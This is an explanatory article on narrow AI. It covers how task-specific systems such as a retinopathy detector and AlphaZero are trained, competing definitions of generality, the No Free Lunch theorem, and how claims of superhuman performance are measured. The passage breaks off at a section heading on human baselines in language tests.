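# Narrow AI: superhuman at particular tasks, limited beyond them, and dependent on human design, training and validation

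## How a system is trained for one task

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks and needs retraining or redesign before it can do others. Chess programs are the standard example. The best ones beat every human player but can do nothing else. Self-driving cars and programs that look for disease in medical images are also narrow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves self-driving cars out of its scope for that reason. People usually contrast narrow AI with general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models on broad data, and the models can then perform many tasks without being built separately for each one.

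A task is a kind of problem with specified inputs, permitted outputs and a measure of success. In chess, the input is a position, the permitted outputs are the legal moves, and the measure of success is the result of the game. Someone has to define all three before a system can start to learn. Most current systems, narrow or general, come from machine learning, in which programmers write a procedure that derives a method from examples or practice, rather than writing the method themselves.

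### Learning from labelled examples

The part that learns is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine which output each input produces. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network with 22 million parameters to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. The network's input is the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of the back of the eye. Its main output is an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient has disease serious enough for referral to a specialist.

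Training is a loop. The network computes a grade for an image, the training program compares that grade with the correct one, and it then changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction makes the error smaller. It does the same for every image in the collection, many times over. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the error, each step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where the gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the error changes as each parameter changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The name for this is gradient descent, and back-propagation is the method that calculates the gradient. Nothing in the loop refers to eyes. The images, the correct grades and the choice of error measure are what turn the finished function into a detector of eye disease.

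In the simplest case, the parameters start at random values. Gulshan and colleagues instead started from a network already trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which sped up training and improved the result. Training an already trained network further, on a new task or on more specialised data, is called fine-tuning.

An image together with its correct grade is a labelled example, and labels are expensive. The team collected 128,175 images from screening sites in the United States and three eye hospitals in India, and paid 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees to grade them, with each image graded three to seven times. For the American images that the team later used for testing, the correct grade was the majority vote of eight specialists. They were unanimous on only 19.6% of the images that the majority considered serious enough for referral.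 The network's score therefore measures agreement with a panel of doctors, and Gulshan and colleagues accept that the network may do badly on subtle signs that most of the panel would miss.

The examples also have a training distribution, which is the range of situations they come from and how often each occurs. Even when a network is used on the same kinds of image it was trained on, their proportions can differ. The team deliberately included extra diseased eyes, so that 28.1% of the development images assessed for referable disease showed it, compared with 7.8% in the American test images, which came from ordinary screening.

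A good score on the training images proves little, because a function with millions of parameters can fit their peculiarities. The team therefore used 80% of its development images to adjust the parameters and kept back 20% to make choices such as when to stop training. Because those choices were fitted to the 20%, the team could not use these images for the final test either. The final figures came from two held-out test sets, which were not used in development. One had 9,963 images from the American screening programme, and the other had 1,748 from three hospitals in France. At the setting meant for screening, the network caught 97.5% of referable cases in the American set and correctly cleared 93.4% of the other patients. In the French set the figures were 96.1% and 93.9%. The French result is more reassuring because the American test images came from the same organisation that had supplied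 much of the training data.

The network learned to recognise only diabetic retinopathy and a related swelling of the retina, and Gulshan and colleagues warn that it may miss other lesions. The screening system that grew out of this work does the same task and has since examined more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 of these people and found that the system detected 97.0% of severe cases among photographs clear enough to grade.

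### Learning from a score

Labeling training data requires someone who knows the correct answer. Nobody knows the best move for certain in most chess positions, and a program that only copied experts would have trouble surpassing them. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of labels. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely.

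AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through reinforcement learning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. The program is not told that a queen is worth more than a pawn. It learns by playing against itself, with the current network choosing the moves for both sides, so its opponent improves as it does.

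The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and a forecast *v* of the game's result. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero runs a tree search, which explores moves, replies and replies to those replies, branching out from the current position. The tree is far too large to explore completely, so AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which follows one line of play at a time. At each step, the search favours moves that it has rarely tried, to which the network gives a high probability and that have led to promising positions so far. After the search has followed many lines, the number of times it tried each move available in the current position gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move.

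Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game, so (z − v)² is large when the forecast v was wrong. The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** is smallest when the network's move probabilities, **p**, match those from the search, **π**. The last term, c‖θ‖², discourages extreme parameter values. Much of the network's improvement comes from the middle term. A search generally finds better moves than the network would propose without one, so a network trained to imitate the search improves, and the improved network then guides a better search.

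The chess network started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the network won 155, lost six and drew the rest. Stockfish examined roughly a thousand times as many positions per second. Because the opponent was a program, the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess depends on the earlier finding that such programs already outplayed people.

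AlphaZero was a step towards generality in one respect, because the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, learned three games. But according to the 2017 paper, the team trained a separate instance for each game. Each trained player is therefore narrow, and the one that mastered chess cannot play Go. People also gave each player the rules of its game and a way to represent the board and the moves as numbers. In 2018, DeepMind researchers described AI systems more broadly as "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

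### "Narrow AI" and "weak AI"

Many writers use "narrow AI" and "weak AI" as synonyms, though the terms began as answers to different questions. The philosopher John Searle introduced "weak AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because programs let researchers state and test psychological hypotheses precisely. He used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle did not object to the weak view. He argued against the strong view by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. The man hands out answers as good as a native speaker's but understands none of them.

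Searle's argument doesn't depend on how many tasks a program can do. On his view, a machine as versatile as a person could still understand nothing, and its lack of understanding wouldn't make it any narrower.

The term "narrow AI" refers to a system's limited range. Its origin is less certain. Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher, believed he had picked it up from one of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's books, and used it for systems "highly intelligent in some narrow domain", such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel adds that Kurzweil contrasted "narrow AI" with "strong AI", which mixed the narrow/general distinction with the weak/strong one. Goertzel disliked that pairing, partly because Searle had already used the term "strong AI", and also thought "weak" an odd word for a machine as good at chess as Deep Blue. He preferred "artificial general intelligence",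 or AGI, a name his colleague Shane Legg had suggested for a book around 2002.

### From Deep Blue to general-purpose models

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by combining a search through possible moves with an evaluation function, a formula for scoring positions. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces such formulas back to the earliest days of computer chess. Human experts designed the features that the formulas scored. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned first from the games of human experts and then from self-play, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. In 2017 AlphaZero learned from self-play without the human games. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins after training on structures that laboratories had already determined. Two of its developers received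 a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. One of them, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized".

General-purpose models grew out of a change in the training task. The training program hides a word in a sentence, or cuts the text off, and the network has to predict what is missing. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) call this self-supervised learning in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so nobody needs to pay specialists to label it, and the training data can include a large part of the internet. Predicting missing words is rarely useful in itself, but a network that does it well across such varied text acquires parameters that are useful for many other tasks. This broad first stage is called pre-training. Developers can then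 fine-tune the model for a particular use with far fewer examples than they would need to train one from scratch.

A model may not need further training to take on a new task. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020, could do many tasks passably when a user described them in a prompt, which does not change any of the model's parameters. AlphaZero, by contrast, needed a new training run for each new game. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to work from prompts in this way, or expected it to.

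People are still involved at every stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers collect and clean the training data. After pre-training, they fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human judgements of its answers or on automatic checks in fields such as mathematics and programming. They alternate training with tests until the results meet their specification. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

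The label "narrow" is still hard to apply, even with the arrival of general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, the successor to the program that Hassabis calls specialised, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models that predict protein structure to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. The report also describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning that they are excellent on some very hard tests and poor at some basic tasks.

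What does "narrow" mean if experts can classify one system as narrow and a closely related one as not? It is also unclear what superhuman skill at one task shows about a system's other abilities, when a program that outplays people at chess cannot play Go. If a model can start a new task from a one-sentence instruction, how much do people still have to design, supply and check?

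## What makes a system narrow

Experts can disagree about whether AlphaFold 3 is narrow because they judge a system's range in different ways. Some look at the tasks it can do now, while others consider how well it would handle tasks that nobody prepared it for. A system can seem general by one measure and narrow by the other, and the best-known definitions differ mainly in which measure they use.

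### Performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system separately on performance and on generality. Performance is how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English, for example, competes only with people who are literate and fluent in it. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level. Their table, slightly shortened, looks like this:

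| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Online crowdwork by people |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
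| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The assessment of language models dates from September 2023, so the last column describes models that are now several generations old.

Performance and generality are rated separately, so superhuman skill does not make a system more general. AlphaZero has the highest possible performance rating and is still classed as narrow. The full table lists the language models of 2023 twice, as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple programming, and as emerging general AI overall. The general rating is lower because it depends on the level a system reaches at most tasks rather than at its best ones.

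The scheme is less clear about where narrowness ends. Morris and colleagues define a narrow system as one for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and a general one as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They leave open which tasks a test should include and what share of them a general system must pass. Their table also has no rule for counting tasks, so whether AlphaFold 3 is narrow may depend on whether someone treats predicting protein structures and predicting how proteins interact as one task or several.

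### A score over every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) avoids the problem of choosing tasks by including all of them. It defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. Shane Legg also suggested the name "AGI" and later co-authored the table above.

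In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a capable agent will change its guess after enough rounds. Chess fits the same pattern, with positions as observations, moves as actions and a reward for winning.

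To score an agent π, Legg and Hutter add up its results over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

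The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of K(μ). The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would not be finite. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Its V is high for chess, but chess is only one of infinitely many environments and has a tiny weight because it is fairly complex. Deep Blue earns little reward in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. The learner picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

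A slightly better learner, whose table covers the last two actions, scores higher still. For example, it can learn to alternate in an environment that rewards the agent for switching between "up" and "down". The basic learner cannot learn this because its table does not record the previous action.

On this view, a narrow system performs poorly outside a few environments, however well it does inside them. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

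The measure has serious problems as a practical test. No program can compute K in general, so researchers could only estimate the score. The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the descriptions. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess would have a very short description and Deep Blue would rise in the ranking. Legg and Hutter accept that the ranking can change, but they expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly capable agents.

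*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the further objection that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determines the score. A 100-bit environment has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and most tasks people care about are surely more complex, so a system could be competent at thousands of them and barely raise its score.

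### Situations that nobody foresaw

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game ranks lowest. It does not generalise at all, because it can never encounter anything new.

Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task when they fall within a familiar range. A classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally when it sorts new ones, and so does the retinopathy detector when it grades a new patient's photograph.

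Broad generalisation is the ability to handle unforeseen situations across a wide family of related tasks without further human help. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In 2019, he wrote that arguably no AI system had reached this level. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. His only examples are humans and possibly other intelligent species.

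These grades depend on who must not have seen a situation before. System-centric generalisation requires only that the situation be new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation requires that it be new to the developers too. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. The program has learned nothing from the photographs, so even those thousand are new to it in the system-centric sense. But the rules contain what the engineer learned from them, so a fair test has to use other photographs. Chollet points out that the two notions become the same if one counts the developer as part of the system.

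The stricter notion changes how one interprets many test results. If a benchmark has fifty different tasks and developers know them in advance, they can prepare a system for each one. Chollet would say that the benchmark then measures fifty skills rather than a general ability, even though it looks like a test of breadth.

A thousand narrow programs could be bundled behind a switch that selects the right one for each task. The bundle is broad by a simple count of tasks, although Morris and colleagues would also ask whether it can learn new skills. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings, so the bundle would earn credit on their measure for every environment it handles. Chollet would consider it as narrow as its parts, because it has no way to approach a task that none of its programs covers.

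### How developers can "buy" skill

Chollet's best-known argument is that skill at one task, however high, does not show general ability. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system's skill at a task comes from some mixture of the knowledge its developers built in, its experience of the task, and its own power to generalise.
2. With enough built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled while generalising very little.
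3. With enough training data, it can also become highly skilled while generalising very little.
4. General ability is the power to acquire new skills and solve unforeseen problems.
5. So high skill at a task that the developers knew in advance does not show general ability, unless the tester also accounts for the built-in knowledge, the experience and how far the test departs from both.

The second premise is easy to accept. If an engineer works out the answer to an intelligence-test question and writes it into a program, the program will get that question right, but nobody would call it intelligent, because the engineer did the thinking. The same is true of Deep Blue, on a much larger scale.

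Chollet describes a game-playing program that uses a table of situations, each stored with the right action. When a new situation arrives, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. Adding data makes the nearest match closer and the play better, but it does not improve the program's ability to generalise, which depends only on how the program measures similarity. Chollet argues that such a table could "solve" any video game if it had unlimited data. In this sense, developers can increase a program's skill by adding either knowledge or data.

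The table is an idealisation, because chess has far too many positions for anyone to store a dense sample of them. AlphaZero's network therefore has to do more than copy the nearest match. Chollet accepts that dense sampling is impractical for many real tasks, and cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive from examples alone. But the conclusion depends only on the weaker premise that more data can raise a system's skill without widening the range of tasks it can do. This was true of AlphaZero, since more practice at chess did not teach its chess-playing network any Go.

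OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, is also narrow. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

The fourth premise is a definition that not everyone shares. Morris and colleagues deliberately judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they came to do it. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when people only want the system to do one task. A clinic that needs to detect diabetic retinopathy has no reason to care whether the detector could learn chess. The argument matters when someone uses success at one task to predict success at others.

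People often expect someone who is good at one task to be good at others, and with some justification. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it within one lifetime, using abilities that did not evolve for the game. The best explanation for their skill is a general ability to learn.

Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that human experts had built in. AlphaZero can get through the equivalent of decades of human play in a day, according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020).

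Probability makes the difference plain. Let S stand for playing chess very well and G for being a capable general learner. The strength of S as evidence for G depends on the ratio

P(S | G) / P(S | not G)

where P(S | G) is the probability of S given G. Among people, hardly anyone without a general ability to learn plays chess very well, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is large. Among programs, many specialised ones play superbly, so the denominator is large and S says little about G. Even for a person, the inference supports only an ability to learn. It does not mean that a chess grandmaster who has never played Go would be any good at it.

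The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something difficult, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. Chollet answers that this complaint confuses a process with its product. In his view, the researchers who created a chess program showed intelligence, and the program is what they produced. This argument works well for Deep Blue but is less convincing for AlphaZero, which found its strategies through its own practice. For AlphaZero, Chollet's case has to rest on how much it practiced.

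### One algorithm, many narrow players

The name "AlphaZero" covers both a training algorithm and the players it produces. The algorithm is fairly general, since it mastered chess, shogi and Go, but each player learned only one of them. The only setting Silver and colleagues changed for each game was the amount of random noise that encouraged the program to explore, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They wrote that earlier chess engines could not carry over to other problems "without significant human effort".

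Tomašev and colleagues applied the AlphaZero algorithm to games much more alike than chess and Go. They tested nine small changes to the rules of chess to see how each would affect play. One bans castling, another stops pawns from ever moving two squares, and a third lets players capture their own pieces. The board, pieces and starting position stay the same. The team trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, with the same settings, for a million training steps.

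The relative values of the pieces shifted from one variant to another. In "torpedo" chess, where a pawn can move two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 54.0% at one minute per move, compared with 50.8% in classical chess. The team had no strong opponent to test the new players against, so it relied partly on the judgement of a co-author, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

A person who knows chess could start playing any of the nine variants at once, treating it as chess with a twist. The team repeated AlphaZero's whole training process for each variant because it wanted near-optimal play. The experiment did not measure how much skill would carry over, so it does not show that the classical AlphaZero player would fail if its search used the new rules.

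Whether AlphaZero is narrow depends on whether the name refers to a trained player, which covers one set of rules, or to the algorithm, which covers a family of board games and probably more. In 2019 Chollet knew of no use for the algorithm outside board games, but a year later Tomašev and colleagues cited its use in controlling quantum systems.

Supplying new rules and starting another training run takes much less work than redesigning a conventional chess engine, so the algorithm reduces human effort but does not eliminate it. Language models are harder to classify because the same trained parameters are used for many tasks.

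### Are people general?

Morris and colleagues and Chollet both use people as their standard for generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are not general themselves. They think that evolution tuned humans for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people mistake this range of tasks for generality because they cannot perceive what lies outside it.

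Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, as their main example. Programs much stronger than Carlsen are not especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. They add that some animals do things people cannot do well, such as navigating by echolocation.

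Generality depends on how many different things a system can do or learn. A person can learn chess, plumbing and medicine to a useful standard, while Stockfish can play only chess. The Carlsen example shows only that human performance at chess is limited. One would expect a generalist to be worse than a specialist at the specialist's own task.

Chollet offers better evidence for his view that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a program that simply goes to the farthest remaining point each time. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and more or less helpless in four. The tasks in each comparison are mathematically similar, but people do well mainly at the ones that resemble moving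 around in the physical world. Observers often report that narrow AI also fails at tasks similar to those it does well.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. A brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, so Hassabis calls brains "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

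Hassabis and Musk are right that failing to be universal does not make people narrow. But the comparison with a Turing machine does little to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, because an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and this remains true while it is running a chess engine. The claim about learning is more relevant, but it sets aside limits on time and data, which are what matter in practice. Chollet's lookup table could also master a great deal with unlimited data.

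Much of the dispute over whether people are general or specialised disappears once each side states its range of tasks. People are extremely specialised relative to all computable tasks, but extremely general compared with AlphaZero. Chollet makes the same point about the human body, which evolved for life on the savanna and can also swim, climb mountains and play basketball, but would not survive in most of the universe.

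Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to drop the word "general" and measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's position. The range of tasks humans can do is still a reasonable yardstick, as long as nobody mistakes it for the range of all possible tasks.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which has several versions. In 1996, the mathematician David Wolpert proved the version for learning from labelled examples. He showed that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems.

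For example, if three inputs, A, B and C, can each have the label 0 or 1, there are eight possible labellings, from 000 to 111. A learner sees that A is 1 and B is 0, and has to predict C. Only 100 and 101 fit these labels. If all eight labellings were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so C has an equal chance of being 0 or 1.

A cleverer prediction method does not help. Whatever labels the learner sees for A and B, two labellings remain possible, and any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every method that always makes a definite prediction is therefore right for exactly four of the eight labellings.

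*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the functions that fit a set of labelled data. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, k^(n−m) functions fit. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each label. For example, when n = 3, k = 2 and m = 2, two functions remain, one for each label.

The result depends on the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 35% and the other six have 5% each. A learner that has seen two 1s should predict a third, and will be right with probability 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 87.5%. If the first two labels differ, the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Overall, a learner that predicts a repeat after two matching labels is right 80% of the time, and one that predicts a different label is right 20%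 of the time. The first learner does better only because its built-in assumption suits these probabilities.

The theorem therefore shows that learning needs assumptions, and that no set of assumptions suits every conceivable problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly points out that every set of candidate functions a learner might choose from fails in some situations, and that statistical learning theory does not identify a good set before anyone has looked at the data.

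Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to show that truly general AI is not feasible. That is right if "truly general" means good at every computable task. But Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real tasks are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible functions. Almost all functions in a uniform sample are patternless. Fewer than one random bit string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. But real data sets compress very well, so they belong to a small and highly structured minority.

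Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether neural networks have assumptions that suit this minority. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks predicted new cases well, even though their design was a bad match for images whose neighbouring pixels have no meaningful relation to each other.

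In another experiment, language models with random parameters produced simple repeating sequences far more often than irregular ones, which showed a bias toward simplicity before any training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorem "should play no part" in debates about which assumptions to build into models.

The experiment with tables is good evidence that one kind of learner can suit very different tasks. But the team trained a separate network on each data set, so the result is about how general the learning method is, not how general any single trained network is. As with AlphaZero, a broad method can produce networks that are each narrow.

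Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data have a shared structure, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why?" They give the example of a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations. Most people would guess that the function returns 0 for 0, but a cubic formula that also fits returns 9. The first guess seems simpler, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness, because it depends on the reference machine.

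Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to the argument that simple assumptions will keep working because they have worked in the past. Suppose a learner has seen a hundred tasks with three inputs each, and in each task all three inputs had the same label. If every possible sequence of tasks is equally likely, the next task is still equally likely to have any of the eight possible labellings. The same holds for evolution. If a population starts with equal numbers of creatures embodying each possible function, those that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

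Their solution is to favour accessible predictors, meaning those that a short program can produce from the information already available. Their ideal predictor combines all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. No other predictor can do substantially better unless its code contains extra information about the data. This guarantee is only comparative, so the ideal predictor might still be inaccurate. It is also impossible to run on a computer. But the guarantee gives a reason to prefer some assumptions without relying on their past success.

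This disagreement is about how to justify the assumptions that learners rely on. Neither side thinks that real tasks are a uniform sample, so the theorem does not limit how many real tasks a single system can do. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with finite resources will do better if it concentrates them on a few tasks than if it spreads them over many. That is plausible when tasks have nothing in common and compete for the same resources. But when tasks share structure, practice at one can improve performance at another, so a system loses less by covering many tasks. How much structure real tasks share is an empirical question.

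## What counts as superhuman

Morris and colleagues rate both AlphaZero and AlphaFold as superhuman, but for different reasons. AlphaZero beat a chess program that was already stronger than the best human players, while AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which nobody could do by hand. Researchers have also called language programs superhuman for outscoring online workers, some of whom earned $3.60 an hour. Whether a system counts as superhuman depends on which people it was compared with and what help they had.

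### Better than whom?

Strictly, a superhuman system is better than every human at a stated task under stated conditions. Many claims use a weaker standard. A system may be better than the average person, or even the average expert, and still lose to the best individuals. A system that beats every individual may still lose to a group of experts working together with their usual tools.

Medical diagnosis shows how much these standards can differ. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, gave 21 general physicians difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and barred them from looking anything up. The physicians correctly diagnosed 19.9% of cases on average, and the best of them 41%. In a later round of the same test, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians averaged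 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references. The doctors who originally solved the cases are an even harder standard, since their published diagnoses are the answer key and they therefore score 100% by definition.

A program that got 30% of these cases right would be far better than the average person, who would presumably solve almost none, and better than the average physician working from memory. It would be worse than the average physician with a textbook, the best physician without one, and the original doctors. Its maker could truthfully say that it beats doctors, even though doctors with a textbook beat it.

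The strict sense is hard to establish because nobody can test every human. The evidence comes closest in competitive games, where strong players seek each other out, so a system that reliably beats the champion would very probably beat everyone else. Medicine has no champion, so outperforming the best of 21 physicians doesn't show that a system would outperform every physician.

### Elo ratings

Chess federations rank players with the Elo system, which estimates each player's strength from past results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

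E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The expected score is not the chance of winning. A player can average 0.91 by winning 91 games in 100 and losing nine, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. AlphaZero's 155 wins and 839 draws in 1,000 games against Stockfish make 574.5 points, which implies a lead of about 52 rating points. Deep Blue's 3½ to 2½ win over Kasparov implies a lead of about 58, but this estimate is much less reliable because it rests on six games. Kasparov would have won the match if he had won one of the two games he lost.

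Rating differences can be added, so they can also support an indirect claim like the one about AlphaZero. If Stockfish were rated 400 points above the best human, AlphaZero would be about 452 points above, with an expected score of 0.93 against that human. The addition is valid only if playing strength is a single quantity, so that whoever can beat the stronger opponent can also beat the weaker one.

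A program that beats the best human players may still lose to weaker ones. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a version of Deep Blue that defeats a world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is "good at chess". Something similar has happened in Go, where people found odd strategies that beat superhuman programs.

An average score can completely hide this kind of weakness. A program that always beats 99 of its 100 opponents and always loses to the other one averages 0.99. A program rated 800 Elo points above every opponent also averages about 0.99. The first program is riskier to rely on, especially if the 99 losing opponents can copy the one that wins.

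### Human-normalised scores

Researchers who train systems on many different video games cannot simply add up the points, because a thousand points may be a triumph in one game and a poor start in another. They often use the human-normalised score instead:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. If the agent scores 58, the human tester 30 and random play 2, the result is (58 − 2)/(30 − 2), or 200%. Random play gets 0% on this scale and the human tester gets 100%.

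The percentage depends on the human tester. If the 30 points came from someone with two hours' practice and the world record is 300, the same agent scores 56/298, or about 19%, when measured against the record holder. A score of 200% also does not mean twice the skill, since the second 30 points in a game may be much easier or harder to get than the first.

Averaging scores over games can also mislead. If a system scores 50% on nine games and 2,000% on a tenth, its mean is 245%, even though the tester beats it at nine of the ten games. The median is 50%. Some researchers cap each game's score at 100% before averaging, which lowers the mean to 55%. A percentage can also be very large because the tester barely beat random play. If random play scores 2 points and the tester scores 3, an agent that scores 12 gets 1,000%. The safest practice is to publish the score for every game.

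Averages within a single task have the same weakness. Burden argues that a success rate is of little use unless you know how hard the items were. A system that solves 80% of a set of mazes is probably better than one that solves 50%, but all the mazes may have been trivial. Burden would rather estimate what a system can handle, such as the largest maze it solves reliably, because adding easy mazes to the test would not change that figure. This takes more work, since the tester has to understand what makes a maze hard.

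### Human baselines in language tests

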